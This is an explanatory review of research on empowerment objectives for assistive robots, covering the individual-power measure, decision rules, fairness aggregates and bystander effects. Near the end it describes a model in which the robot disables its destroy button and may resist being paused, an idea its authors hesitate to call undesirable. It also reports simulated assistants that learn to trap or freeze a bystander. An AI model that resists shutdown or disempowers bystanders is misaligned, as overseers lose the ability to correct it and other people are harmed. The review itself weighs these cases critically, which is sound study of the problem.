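In the only published test of the measure as a robot's objective, Heitzig and Potham built a small grid world where a similar door, locked this time, stood between a simulated person and part of the grid. Only the robot could unlock it. Every open cell counted as a possible goal. The program first learned how a person would act for each goal and then, by trial and error, how the robot should act. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the person's way. This shows that a robot can learn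 to increase individual power in a very small world. Whether the measure has an advantage over channel capacity remains untested, and channel capacity would also favour opening the door.

### Which requirement forces which part

Heitzig and Potham place six requirements on goal-attainment capability. It must be 1 when the person has reached the goal and less than 1 before that, because the goal may stop mattering first. It must be 0 exactly when the person has no chance of reaching the goal. It must depend only on the probabilities of what happens and, before the goal is reached, only on the capabilities in the possible next states. It must increase with those capabilities, and an outcome that two situations share must not affect which of them ranks higher.

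The theorem that underlies expected utility shows that these requirements can only be met by some kind of average over the next states. Using the plain average and multiplying it by a constant γ are further assumptions, which the paper calls a "pragmatic choice", the simplest form that fits.

The requirements on individual power determine more of its formula:

| Requirement | What it forces |
|---|---|
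| Goals count regardless of their names, more capability is always better, goals that are equally attainable in two states do not affect which state ranks higher, and adding an unreachable goal changes nothing | A sum over goals of some increasing function of capability |
| Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power | A function that curves upwards |
| Delaying every goal equally does not change which state ranks higher | A power function, C^ζ with ζ above 1 |
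| Power adds up across two unrelated situations | The logarithm |

The preference for reliability is the most debatable of these. With ζ = 2, a person who is sure to achieve whichever of two results they choose has 1 bit of power, while a person with a 50% chance of achieving whichever of four results they choose has 0 bits. Someone choosing between careers might well prefer four options with a 50% chance of success in each.

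The requirements leave the value of ζ open. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2, for symmetry. A person who can bring about any of k final outcomes scores log₂ k. If a fair lottery picks the outcome whatever the person does, they score (1 − ζ) log₂ k, which is −log₂ k when ζ = 2. (Negative scores cannot occur if the present state always satisfies some goal on the list, as the paper otherwise requires.) This symmetry is mathematically neat but is not evidence about what people value, and several results below depend on the value of ζ.

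### The link to channel capacity

The two measures are closest when a single action leads to a final outcome. In that case, individual power is never lower than channel capacity if every outcome is a goal, the person always takes the best action for their goal, and ζ is 1.

The proof uses the scores from the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which measure how far each action's outcome distribution is from a reference distribution. For any reference distribution, the highest score is at least the capacity. One reference distribution comes from dividing each outcome's highest probability under any action by Z, the sum of these highest probabilities. Under any action, an outcome's probability is at most Z times its reference probability, so no action scores more than log₂ Z. The capacity is therefore at most log₂ Z, which is the individual power.

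With the random door and one step from cell 3, the best probabilities are 1 for cell 2, 1 for cell 3 and ½ for cell 4. Individual power is log₂ 2.5, or 1.32 bits, compared with a capacity of 1.17 bits. With ζ = 2 it falls to log₂ 2.25, which happens to equal the capacity. In general, when ζ is above 1, individual power is an upper bound on the maximum of I − (ζ − 1)H, where I is the mutual information between action and outcome, and H is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the action is known. This maximum is never greater than the capacity. If nothing is random, all these measures equal log₂ k.

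Individual power can also be high when the person has no control. Suppose the person in cell 1 sits on a conveyor belt that carries them through all six cells, one per step, whatever they do. They reach every goal on the list, so with γ = 0.9 and ζ = 2 they score 1.92 bits, the same as someone in cell 1 who can walk freely through an open door. The channel capacity of the person on the belt is zero. The 2025 preprint suggests avoiding this by choosing goals so that every path fulfils exactly one, such as "end in cell 4". Someone without influence then never scores above zero. The 2026 definition requires only that every state belong to some goal, so the person on the belt can still get a high score.

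### People who choose imperfectly

Channel capacity assumes the person can use every option perfectly. Individual power depends on the robot's model of how the person chooses, so extra options can lower it.

Suppose a robot offers a menu of k options, each of which fulfils a different goal. The person is Boltzmann-rational with precision β, and the option they want is worth 1 to them and the others 0. They pick the right one with probability e^β / (e^β + k − 1), so

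$$I_h = \log_2 k + \zeta \log_2 \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+k-1}.$$

The first term increases with the length of the menu and the second decreases. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best length,

$$k^* = \frac{e^{\beta}-1}{\zeta-1}.$$

For β = 2 and ζ = 2 this is 6.4, and six options score slightly better than seven:

| Options | Chance of picking the right one | Individual power | Channel capacity |
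|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits | 1 bit |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits | 2.58 bits |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 bits | 4.32 bits |
| 100 | 7% | −1.05 bits | 6.64 bits |

A robot that maximised channel capacity would keep adding options for ever. The formula with ζ gives a finite best menu length, but the exact length depends as much on the designer's choice of ζ as on the person. It is about 13 options with ζ = 1.5 and about three with ζ = 3.

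The limit also depends on the kind of mistake the person makes. In the Boltzmann model, a longer menu makes mistakes more likely. If the person instead picked at random 10% of the time regardless of the menu's length, individual power would keep rising as the menu grew, just as capacity does. A person searching an alphabetical list of street names may be closer to the second case.

Mistakes also give the robot a reason to ask for confirmation. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* considers a person who wants the robot to do either A or B and gives the wrong answer with probability ε each time. The robot commits itself to act after an order and k − 1 confirmations. If the person fails to confirm, the procedure starts again. The capability for each goal is

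$$C = \frac{\gamma^k (1-\epsilon)^k}{1-\gamma^k q}, \qquad q = 1-(1-\epsilon)^k-\epsilon^k,$$

where q is the probability that the answers conflict. With an error rate of 10% and a discount of 0.99:

| Robot acts after | Wrong action in the end | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| The order alone (k = 1) | 10% | 0.891 |
| One confirmation (k = 2) | 1.2% | 0.964 |
| Two confirmations (k = 3) | 0.1% | 0.958 |
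| Three confirmations (k = 4) | 0.02% | 0.941 |

The robot therefore asks once. A second confirmation would prevent most of the remaining errors, but the delay would do more harm than this would do good. (In the 2025 preprint, the robot asks twice with the same numbers, but this formula gives once.) The robot obeys immediately if the error rate is 1% and asks twice if it is 30%.

The calculation assumes that the robot ignores the person's later power and that its commitment is binding. If the robot took later power into account, it would have another reason to delay an irreversible action, because the person keeps the choice while the robot waits.

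### What attainment guarantees

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect individual power to the information measures. Their paper is also a preprint. According to its statement on AI tools, the language model Claude drafted the text, did the derivations and wrote the code, while one author directed the work and revised the prose. Other model instances looked for errors, and the human authors take full responsibility. The main proof is short and uses standard results, so a reader can check it by hand.

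The setting has N possible goals, all equally likely to an outside observer. No path satisfies two of them, and the starting state does not already guarantee any. Let G be the person's goal, A their actions and ξ the path of states. Then

$$B(s) \;\le\; I(G;\xi \mid s) \;\le\; I(A\to\xi \mid s) \;\le\; \mathcal{E}^{\text{closed}}_T(s \mid \pi_r).$$

From right to left, these are closed-loop human empowerment, the directed information that the person's real behaviour generates, goal revelation (what the path tells an observer about the goal) and a floor that depends on individual power:

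$$B(s) = \log_2 N - h(e) - e\log_2(N-1), \qquad e = 1-\frac{2^{I_h(s)}}{N},$$

where h(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. If individual power is zero or less, the floor is zero.

The upper bound holds because empowerment is a maximum over every rule the person could follow, and their real behaviour is one such rule. The middle inequality holds because directed information splits, as shown earlier, into goal revelation and a second part that is never negative. This split is valid because a goal affects the world only through the person's actions.

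The proof of the lower bound uses an observer who watches the path and guesses whichever goal it satisfies. When the person pursues g, the guess is right whenever they attain g, so it is right with probability at least C_g. Averaged over the goals, the guess is right with probability at least ΣC_g/N. Since each C_g is between 0 and 1 and ζ is at least 1, C_g^ζ is never larger than C_g, so this average is at least ΣC_g^ζ/N, which equals 2^{I_h}/N. The observer is therefore wrong with probability at most e.

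Fano's inequality converts this error rate into bits. The observer needs at most h(e) bits to learn whether the guess was right and, if it was wrong, at most log₂(N − 1) more to learn which of the other goals the person had. Subtracting this uncertainty from log₂ N gives the floor. With four goals, each attainable 90% of the time without a discount, the floor is 1.37 bits for ζ = 1 and 1.00 for ζ = 2, out of a possible 2.

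Increasing individual power therefore raises a guaranteed minimum of goal revelation, though not necessarily revelation itself. There is no similar guarantee in the other direction. In the world of seven switches and four rooms, capacity is 9 bits, but revelation and attainment are both zero.

A designer cannot calculate individual power from a record of what people did, because that power depends on what they would have done with other goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore derive another floor from two averages that such records can provide: how often people attain the goal they pursue, and how many of the listed goals a typical path satisfies, intended or not. This version allows goals to overlap. If people attain their goal 90% of the time and each path satisfies one of four goals on average, revelation is at least 1.37 bits. If each path satisfies 3.6 of the four on average, the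 same success rate is no better than chance and the floor is zero. The floor is also zero on the conveyor belt, because every path there satisfies every goal.

The researchers propose this floor for monitoring a robot in use, not as a reward, because a robot rewarded on its own measurement would have a reason to distort it. Monitoring still requires the success rate, because the floor also rises above zero when people miss their goals more often than chance would explain.

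### Scrambled controls

Swapping a wheelchair's left and right controls did not change goal revelation, even though the person no longer reached their goal. In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' numerical example, a person has one of two goals, and a working interface achieves that goal 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time, it fails in the same way for both goals. An observer learns the goal from the outcome in 90% of cases and nothing in the rest, so revelation is 0.9 bits.

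Swapping the interface's two outcomes leaves revelation at 0.9 bits, because an observer who knows about the swap can still infer what the person wanted. But if the person acts as before, they never get the result they want. With ζ = 1 and no discount, individual power falls from 0.85 bits to minus infinity, and the floor falls from 0.53 bits to zero.

*First Contact* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2022) had already described a simple case of this. If someone shuffles the keys of a keyboard, each key still types exactly one character, so keystrokes carry as much information about the text as before, but the keyboard is much harder to use. The paper's remedy is to add a reward for commands that depend closely on the situation.

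Reddy and colleagues first tested the combined score on data from five earlier settings, including typing by eye gaze and playing Lunar Lander. In every setting, users performed best with the highest-scoring interface. For one of the Lunar Lander data sets, this was true only with a longer horizon, because measuring only the next step ranked the interfaces the wrong way round. The assistant there prevented crashes by overriding many of the player's commands, which reduced the player's influence over the next step but increased it over the end of the round.

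Twelve people then moved a cursor to targets with a mouse whose direction the program had rotated by an unknown angle. The program adjusted the angle to maximise the score, and in under half an hour users reached their targets faster than with random rotations. But the program tended to settle on either no rotation or a half-turn, which reverses every movement. People can learn to use a reversed mouse, so a half-turn is still of some use, but the score could not reliably distinguish it from a normal one.

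Individual power distinguishes a reversed mouse from a normal one only if the robot correctly predicts how people will respond. If the robot predicts that people will keep moving the mouse as before, the reversed mouse scores far worse than the normal one. If it predicts that they will adapt perfectly, the two score the same. Both predictions would be somewhat wrong for a person in their first few minutes with the reversed mouse.

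### How often the measures agree

The switches and the swapped interface are extreme cases, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in the 1,000 random worlds mentioned earlier. The order of the bounds held in all 50,000 states. The floor averaged 0.274 bits, goal revelation 0.497 bits and capacity 0.585 bits.

Individual power averaged 1.228 bits, about twice the capacity, because it counts goals that the person reaches partly by luck. The lowest quantity in the chain is the floor derived from individual power, not individual power itself.

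Most of the remaining uncertainty about the goal came from noise. Of the initial 2.32 bits, 1.69 remained because different actions could lead to the same outcome, and another 0.14 because two goals sometimes called for the same action.

For a robot, the top-ranked state matters most. Revelation and the floor had the same top state in 41.8% of the worlds, and capacity and revelation did in 57.8%. The floor rises with individual power, so revelation and individual power also agreed in 41.8%. Random choices among 50 states would agree only 2% of the time, although Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare the 57.8% to a coin flip. When two measures disagreed, the top state on one usually still ranked high on the other. The state with the highest floor was in the top tenth for revelation in 88.2% of the worlds. Agreement fell as the researchers added actions and outcomes, and a real home has far more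 of both.

### The list of goals and the model of the person

A designer can measure empowerment as channel capacity without listing people's goals or modeling how they pursue them, but must still decide which differences between states count.

The list of goals largely takes over that job, and it can go wrong in similar ways. Every entry counts equally, so a goal listed in many versions gets extra weight. Suppose a robot can take someone to either the kitchen or the library. If the list contains three books and a cup of tea, the library scores 1.58 bits and the kitchen 0, so the robot goes to the library. If the list includes the tea ten times, once for each cup in the cupboard, the kitchen scores 3.32 bits and the robot goes there instead.

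Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this risk of distortion and manipulation, and consider treating every possible state, or every possible continuation of the present path, as a goal, so nobody has to write a list. But this brings back the problem of irrelevant freedom. With three steps and almost no discount, the interface with seven switches would score about 9.2 bits, compared with 4 bits for the interface with four rooms if entering a room ends the interaction.

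Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot maximising individual power can manipulate the choice of its goal list, and they announce a separate manuscript on the problem and a possible fix. For example, a robot that built its list from people's requests might encourage many slightly different requests that it could easily fulfil.

Errors in the model of the person also matter. If the model sets β to 3 when it is really 2, the robot offers 19 options and the person picks the right one only 29% of the time, instead of 60% with six options. The bounds on goal revelation also apply to the real person only as far as the model is accurate. A model in which precision varies with the situation could help by giving the robot a reason to let people make choices when they are rested and have time to think.

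One compromise is to weight each goal by how likely the person is to have it, and update the weights as the robot learns. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the speed of learning could then determine where the robot falls between pure empowerment and ordinary assistance. A robot that learned slowly would keep many options open, while one that learned fast would soon concentrate on a single goal and could again open the wrong door.

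## Raising, preserving or sharing empowerment: the robot's decision rule

Every measure described so far assigns a number of bits to a state. The robot needs a decision rule to act on that number, and two robots that use the same measure with different rules can treat the same door differently.

### From a score to an action

The usual rule is greedy, meaning that the robot moves to the state with the highest score without considering what could follow. In practice, as Shah and colleagues note, programs follow the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest from the present state. This takes little computation, but it gives the robot no reason to start anything that raises the score only later. Suppose the door in the two-room example is locked, and the robot needs one step to unlock it and another to open it. The person waits in cell 3 and the horizon is one step. Unlocking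 the door leaves their empowerment at 1 bit, so a greedy robot has no reason to unlock it.

A robot that maximises a discounted sum of scores will start by unlocking the door. With γ = 0.9, the total is 14.7 bits if the robot unlocks the door and then opens it, compared with 10 bits if the door stays shut for ever.

The same rule lets the robot take options away for a while. Suppose that to open the door in one step, the robot has to stand in cell 2, which leaves the person nowhere to go during that step. A greedy robot won't open the door, because the score would drop to 0. A robot that maximizes a discounted sum opens it whenever γ is above 0.63. That seems reasonable for a single step, but the same arithmetic would let a robot confine someone for a month if the gain afterwards were large enough.

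Adding the score to a task reward, as AvE does, lets the robot trade the person's options for task reward. If each bit earns the robot one point, it will shut an open door whenever doing so gains more than 0.58 points on the task, and it would lock the person in altogether for a large enough reward. A constraint rules out such trades by allowing the robot to pursue its task only in ways that keep the person's score at or above some baseline. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* mentions this as an option for a robot that otherwise tries to work out what its current user wants.

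### Preserving empowerment, compared with what?

Suppose the person is in cell 3 with a horizon of one step. The robot found the door shut and opened it, raising the person's empowerment from 1 bit to 1.58 bits. The robot now has some reason to shut the door again.

| Baseline | Score the robot must not go below | May it shut the door? |
|---|---|---|
| The present state | 1.58 bits | No |
| The state when the robot arrived | 1 bit | Yes |
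| The robot does nothing from now on, and the door stays open | 1.58 bits | No |
| The robot does nothing from now on, and a spring shuts the door | 1 bit | Yes |
| The robot never did anything | 1 bit | Yes |
| A fixed minimum of 1 bit | 1 bit | Yes |
| A fixed minimum of 1.5 bits | 1.5 bits | No |

If the rule forbids the robot from reducing a person's empowerment below its present level, the robot must maintain any increase it provides. Opening a door for someone, for example, raises the baseline, so a robot that might need the door shut later would do better never to open it.

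A robot that only has to match the empowerment a person would have had without it can take back anything it has given, even if the person has come to rely on it. Suppose the person walks through the open door into cell 4 and the robot shuts it behind them. They can now reach cells 4 and 5, which is 1 bit, the same as they would have had in cell 3 if the robot had never come. The robot has met its constraint even though the person can't get home, because a baseline in bits protects the amount of choice a person has but not the particular options.

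If the baseline is what happens when the robot does nothing from now on, the rule treats a door that closes by itself differently from one that doesn't. The robot may let go of a door on a spring but may not push an ordinary door shut, though the person ends up in the same position either way. Some people will find this distinction sensible because it resembles the one between ceasing to help and doing harm.

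A fixed minimum protects people who start with very little empowerment, and it can require the robot to open a door the robot never touched. But the minimum has no definite meaning until the designer chooses the horizon and the outcomes that count. For example, a minimum of 1.5 bits forbids the shut door at a horizon of one step but allows it at two steps, because the person in cell 3 then has 1.58 bits.

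Heitzig and Potham warn that a rule against any decrease may be impossible to satisfy, and this can happen even in the two rooms. The person is in cell 2, with 1.58 bits, and is walking towards cell 1. If the robot lets them pass, their score falls to 1 bit. If it blocks cell 1, they can reach only cells 2 and 3, so their score also falls to 1 bit. The rule forbids both actions and gives the robot no way to choose between them.

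The appendix to *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* suggests a looser test. An action is permissible if the long-run value of human power after it is at least what it would be if power stayed at its present level forever. An action that temporarily reduces human power can therefore pass if later gains make up for the loss. When decline is unavoidable, as with a progressive illness, every action still fails, so the robot would need a second rule for choosing the least bad one.

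### Soft maximisation

Instead of a constraint, Heitzig and Potham have the robot maximise long-run human power, but only softly. It chooses each action a with probability

$$\pi_r(a \mid s) \propto 2^{\beta_r Q(s,a)},$$

where Q is the long-run score of the action in bits and β_r sets how strongly the robot favours the best one. If opening the door scores 0.58 bits more than leaving it shut, the odds of opening it are 1.5 to the power β_r. With β_r = 1 the robot opens it 60% of the time, and with β_r = 10, 98% of the time.

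They want some softness because the robot's model of the world contains errors and the measure almost certainly leaves out some aspects of power that matter. A robot that fully maximises its score will seek out actions the measure overrates and push whatever the measure omits to extremes. They weigh this against the drawback of softness, which is that the robot will sometimes take actions the measure correctly identifies as harmful. They give no value for β_r.

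Softness offers only limited protection, however. With β_r = 1, the robot is 1,024 times less likely to choose an action 10 bits worse than the best one, but if a thousand such actions are available, it picks one of them about half the time. Softness also does little against a large error, since a robot that overrates a harmful action by 10 bits will nearly always choose it over a single safe alternative.

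### What happens to a bystander

All these rules concern one person. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested what happens to another person nearby in *When Empowerment Disempowers*. They posted the preprint in November 2025 and later retitled it *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*.

The test worlds, called Disempower-Grid, are small grids with a user, a bystander, an assistant and boxes that only the assistant can move. Each person earns a reward for reaching their own goal. In some grids, they must touch a key first. The rewards are independent and both people can stand on the same goal square, so the two people are not competing. The simulated people follow shortest-path plans. The assistant does not see their goals and learns by trial and error to raise the user's score.

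| What the assistant can do | What happened in the example grid |
|---|---|
| Walk, and push or pull boxes next to it | It pushed a box into a hallway and shut the bystander in |
| Walk, and only push boxes | It helped the user less but harmed the bystander about as much |
| Move any box, without having a body | The bystander still lost influence, though the assistant could not stand in the way |
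| Move any box and freeze the bystander for a few steps | It learned to freeze the bystander, and did so more often as training went on |

The first version of the study tried four scores for the user: a sampled estimate of empowerment, AvE's variance proxy, the number of states within reach, and the entropy of the final state. All four led to a significant loss for the bystander in all four grids. In the hallway, the user would have gained just as much if the assistant had stepped aside without pushing the box. The assistant could also have pulled the box back afterwards, but its objective didn't reward doing so.

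Yang and colleagues measure the loss as a difference between two discounted totals of the bystander's empowerment:

$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_r).$$

The reference is the random assistant mentioned earlier, and the bystander counts as disempowered if D_B is positive. To estimate empowerment, the program tries each of a person's possible first moves, lets everyone move at random for the rest of the horizon and records where the person ends up. The estimate therefore assumes that people move at random after their first move, although the simulated people walk straight to their goals. The bystander's reward also fell, which suggests that the loss of empowerment is not just a product of this estimate.

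How often the assistant disempowers the bystander depends heavily on the layout. The researchers made 110 variations of the hallway map by moving the key and the goal, and the assistant disempowered the bystander in 106. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, and the assistant could not push the box across it. Because all the variations share the same walls and starting positions, they are closer to a single case than to 110 independent ones.

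The current version covers a wider range of generated layouts. An assistant that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 27% to 56% of them. A second assistant, which knew the user's goal and maximised their chance of reaching it, did so in up to 96%, so knowing what the user wants does not protect other people.

These percentages do not estimate how often a robot would harm a bystander in a real home, because the generator boxes in the user at the start and keeps the remaining boxes off the bystander's shortest path. The user therefore has much to gain and the bystander much to lose. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the effect needs a bottleneck, such as a hallway wide enough for only one. They also prove that the bystander loses overall if the assistant chooses harmful trade-offs often enough and nothing else makes up for them. This proof is nearly a restatement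 of the problem and does not predict which buildings will produce such trade-offs.

### Joint empowerment

The main remedy they tried was to have the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. This raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had done harm, and had no significant effect in the rest. The bystander's reward rose, but the user's fell significantly compared with the assistant that served the user alone. In the layout they show in detail, both people still did better than with a random assistant.

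Yang and colleagues see this as a dilemma, because a robot that helps its user much less may not be worth having, while one that considers others may better match what society wants. They also note that with many bystanders, the robot would need to know what each of them can do.

Adding the user's and the bystander's empowerment with equal weights is a strong remedy for a harm that the assistant could sometimes avoid without any loss to the user. In the hallway, for example, a small weight on the bystander would be enough to make the assistant step aside. The study does not report any intermediate weights. Limiting the assistant's abilities worked badly, since the assistant that could only push boxes was less useful and not much safer.

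Another weakness of the sum is that it still lets the robot take away all of the bystander's empowerment if the user gains more than the bystander loses.

### Protecting the least powerful

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* replaces the sum with an aggregate that gives more weight to people with little power. If person h has individual power I_h, the aggregate is

$$U(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)},$$

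where ξ (xi) is above 0 and sets the aversion to inequality. Take two people and ξ = 1. If each has 1 bit, the terms are ½ and ½, and U is 0. If one has 0 bits and the other 5, the terms are 1 and 1/32, and U is −0.04. The aggregate prefers the equal pair, while a plain sum prefers the unequal one by 5 bits to 2. As long as the first person has nothing, no increase in the second person's power can bring U up to 0.

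The form of this score, like that of individual power, follows from a list of requirements. Most are the earlier requirements with people in place of goals, but two are different. Moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one must raise the score, and adding an all-powerful person must leave it unchanged, which keeps the robot focused on people who lack power.

The parameter ξ determines how firmly the aggregate protects a person's last bit. If everyone involved has 1 bit, no gain to up to 2^ξ − 1 other people can make up for reducing one person to 0. This limit is one other person for ξ = 1, three for ξ = 2 and seven for ξ = 3. The 2025 preprint by Heitzig and Potham recommends a ξ of at least 1 for this reason. But with ξ = 1, the robot would still take one person's last bit if it could raise two others from 1 bit to more than 2 bits each.

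The opposite complaint is that the aversion to inequality is too strong. With ξ = 1, a small change for one person with 0 bits counts as much as the same change for 1,024 people with 10 bits each, and with ξ = 2, as much as for about a million such people. Heitzig and Potham concede that such requirements may look extreme, but defend them by appealing to minimal individual rights. They can also reply that the aggregate never favours making one person worse off just to bring them level with another, because any loss lowers the score. The robot also doesn't have to spend all its effort on a person with 0 bits if it can barely help them. For example, raising a hundred people from 5 bits to 6 outweighs raising one person from 0 to 0.01.

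However, the strong weights make measurement errors more serious. If someone's goals are missing from the robot's list, they look powerless, and the robot gives them priority over people who may be worse off. It gives almost no weight to someone who looks powerful only because their trivial goals are listed many times.

Changes in the number of people also cause problems. Two people with 1 bit each score 0, but one person with 1 bit scores 1, so the score rises if one of the two dies and is no longer counted. Counting the dead at 0 bits would remove any reward for a death, but every birth would still lower the score. Heitzig and Potham assume a fixed set of people in their model, and they expect problems of population ethics when the robot works on a large scale.

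### Spreading power over time

They treat moments much as they treat people. The long-run score is

$$L(s_0) = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sum_t \gamma^t\, 2^{-\eta U(S_t)}\right)^{\rho}\right],$$

where η (eta) sets the aversion to uneven power over time and ρ (rho) the aversion to uncertainty. With ρ = 1, the robot simply minimises an expected discounted total of penalties, and the penalty is largest when people have least power.

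This makes the robot more reluctant to confine someone for a later benefit. In the example where the robot has to stand in cell 2 to open the door, it accepts the step of confinement under a plain discounted sum for any γ above 0.63. Under this formula, with the same empowerment scores and ξ = 1, it has to be more patient to accept that step, with γ above 0.75 for η = 1 or above 0.84 for η = 2.

The order of aggregation also matters. Heitzig and Potham combine people's empowerment at each moment and then combine the results over time. They describe the reverse order too, in which the robot first scores each person's whole life. They chose the first order mainly for practical reasons. For example, it gives a reward for each step, which a learning algorithm can use.

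### Pausing and destroying the robot

When a robot raises people's power, their power depends partly on the robot. Heitzig and Potham examine this dependence in a model with one person and two buttons, one that pauses the robot and one that destroys it. The robot can enable or disable either button. The person has y bits of power with the robot's help and x bits without it, and each working button adds 1 bit because it gives them one more choice. In each step, if the buttons work, the person has the robot paused with probability p and destroys it with probability q.

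In this analysis, the robot usually disables the destroy button and leaves the pause button working, unless a pause is too likely or the robot's help matters too much. Destruction would end that help for good, whereas a pause only interrupts it, and the pause button gives the person a bit of empowerment in the meantime.

How tolerant the robot is depends on a detail of the proof. Heitzig and Potham calculate that a robot whose help raises the person's power from 90 to 100 bits allows pausing if p is below about 1 in 11. But the proof uses a power of the number of bits where their own aggregate has an exponential. With the exponential, and with ξη = 1, the robot leaves the pause button working only if

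$$p < \frac{1}{\gamma\,(2^{\,y-x}-1)}.$$

| Power that the robot's help adds | Highest p the robot accepts (γ = 0.99) |
|---|---|
| 1 bit | Any |
| 2 bits | 34% |
| 5 bits | 3.3% |
| 10 bits | 0.1% |

At 10 bits, the limit is therefore about 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 11. If the person never pauses the robot, the robot leaves the destroy button working only when q is below about 1 in 400,000. The general pattern still holds after the correction, but the robot starts resisting a pause at a much lower level of usefulness.

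Heitzig and Potham say that their robot may refuse to be destroyed or even paused. They are not sure that this is undesirable, because the robot refuses only when refusing increases human power as they measure it. Their argument has some merit for a ventilator or a robot holding up a ceiling, which nobody would want to stop on a whim.

The argument against letting a robot disable its off button is that people need the button most when the robot's measure or model is wrong. A robot that overestimates its own usefulness will calculate a large y − x and disable the button because of that mistake. The model also treats p and q as fixed numbers that do not depend on how the robot behaves, so the robot learns nothing when someone presses a button. But in practice, a person who reaches for the button has often noticed a problem. The model also treats destruction as a permanent loss, though people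 who destroy a faulty robot can often replace it.

Heitzig and Potham's suggestion that the robot allow for its own corruption could help here. If the robot thinks it might one day work against people, a destroy button has a value that the two-button model leaves out. Heitzig and Potham do not calculate whether this value would be enough to keep the button working, and the answer would depend on the robot's estimate of how likely it is to go wrong.
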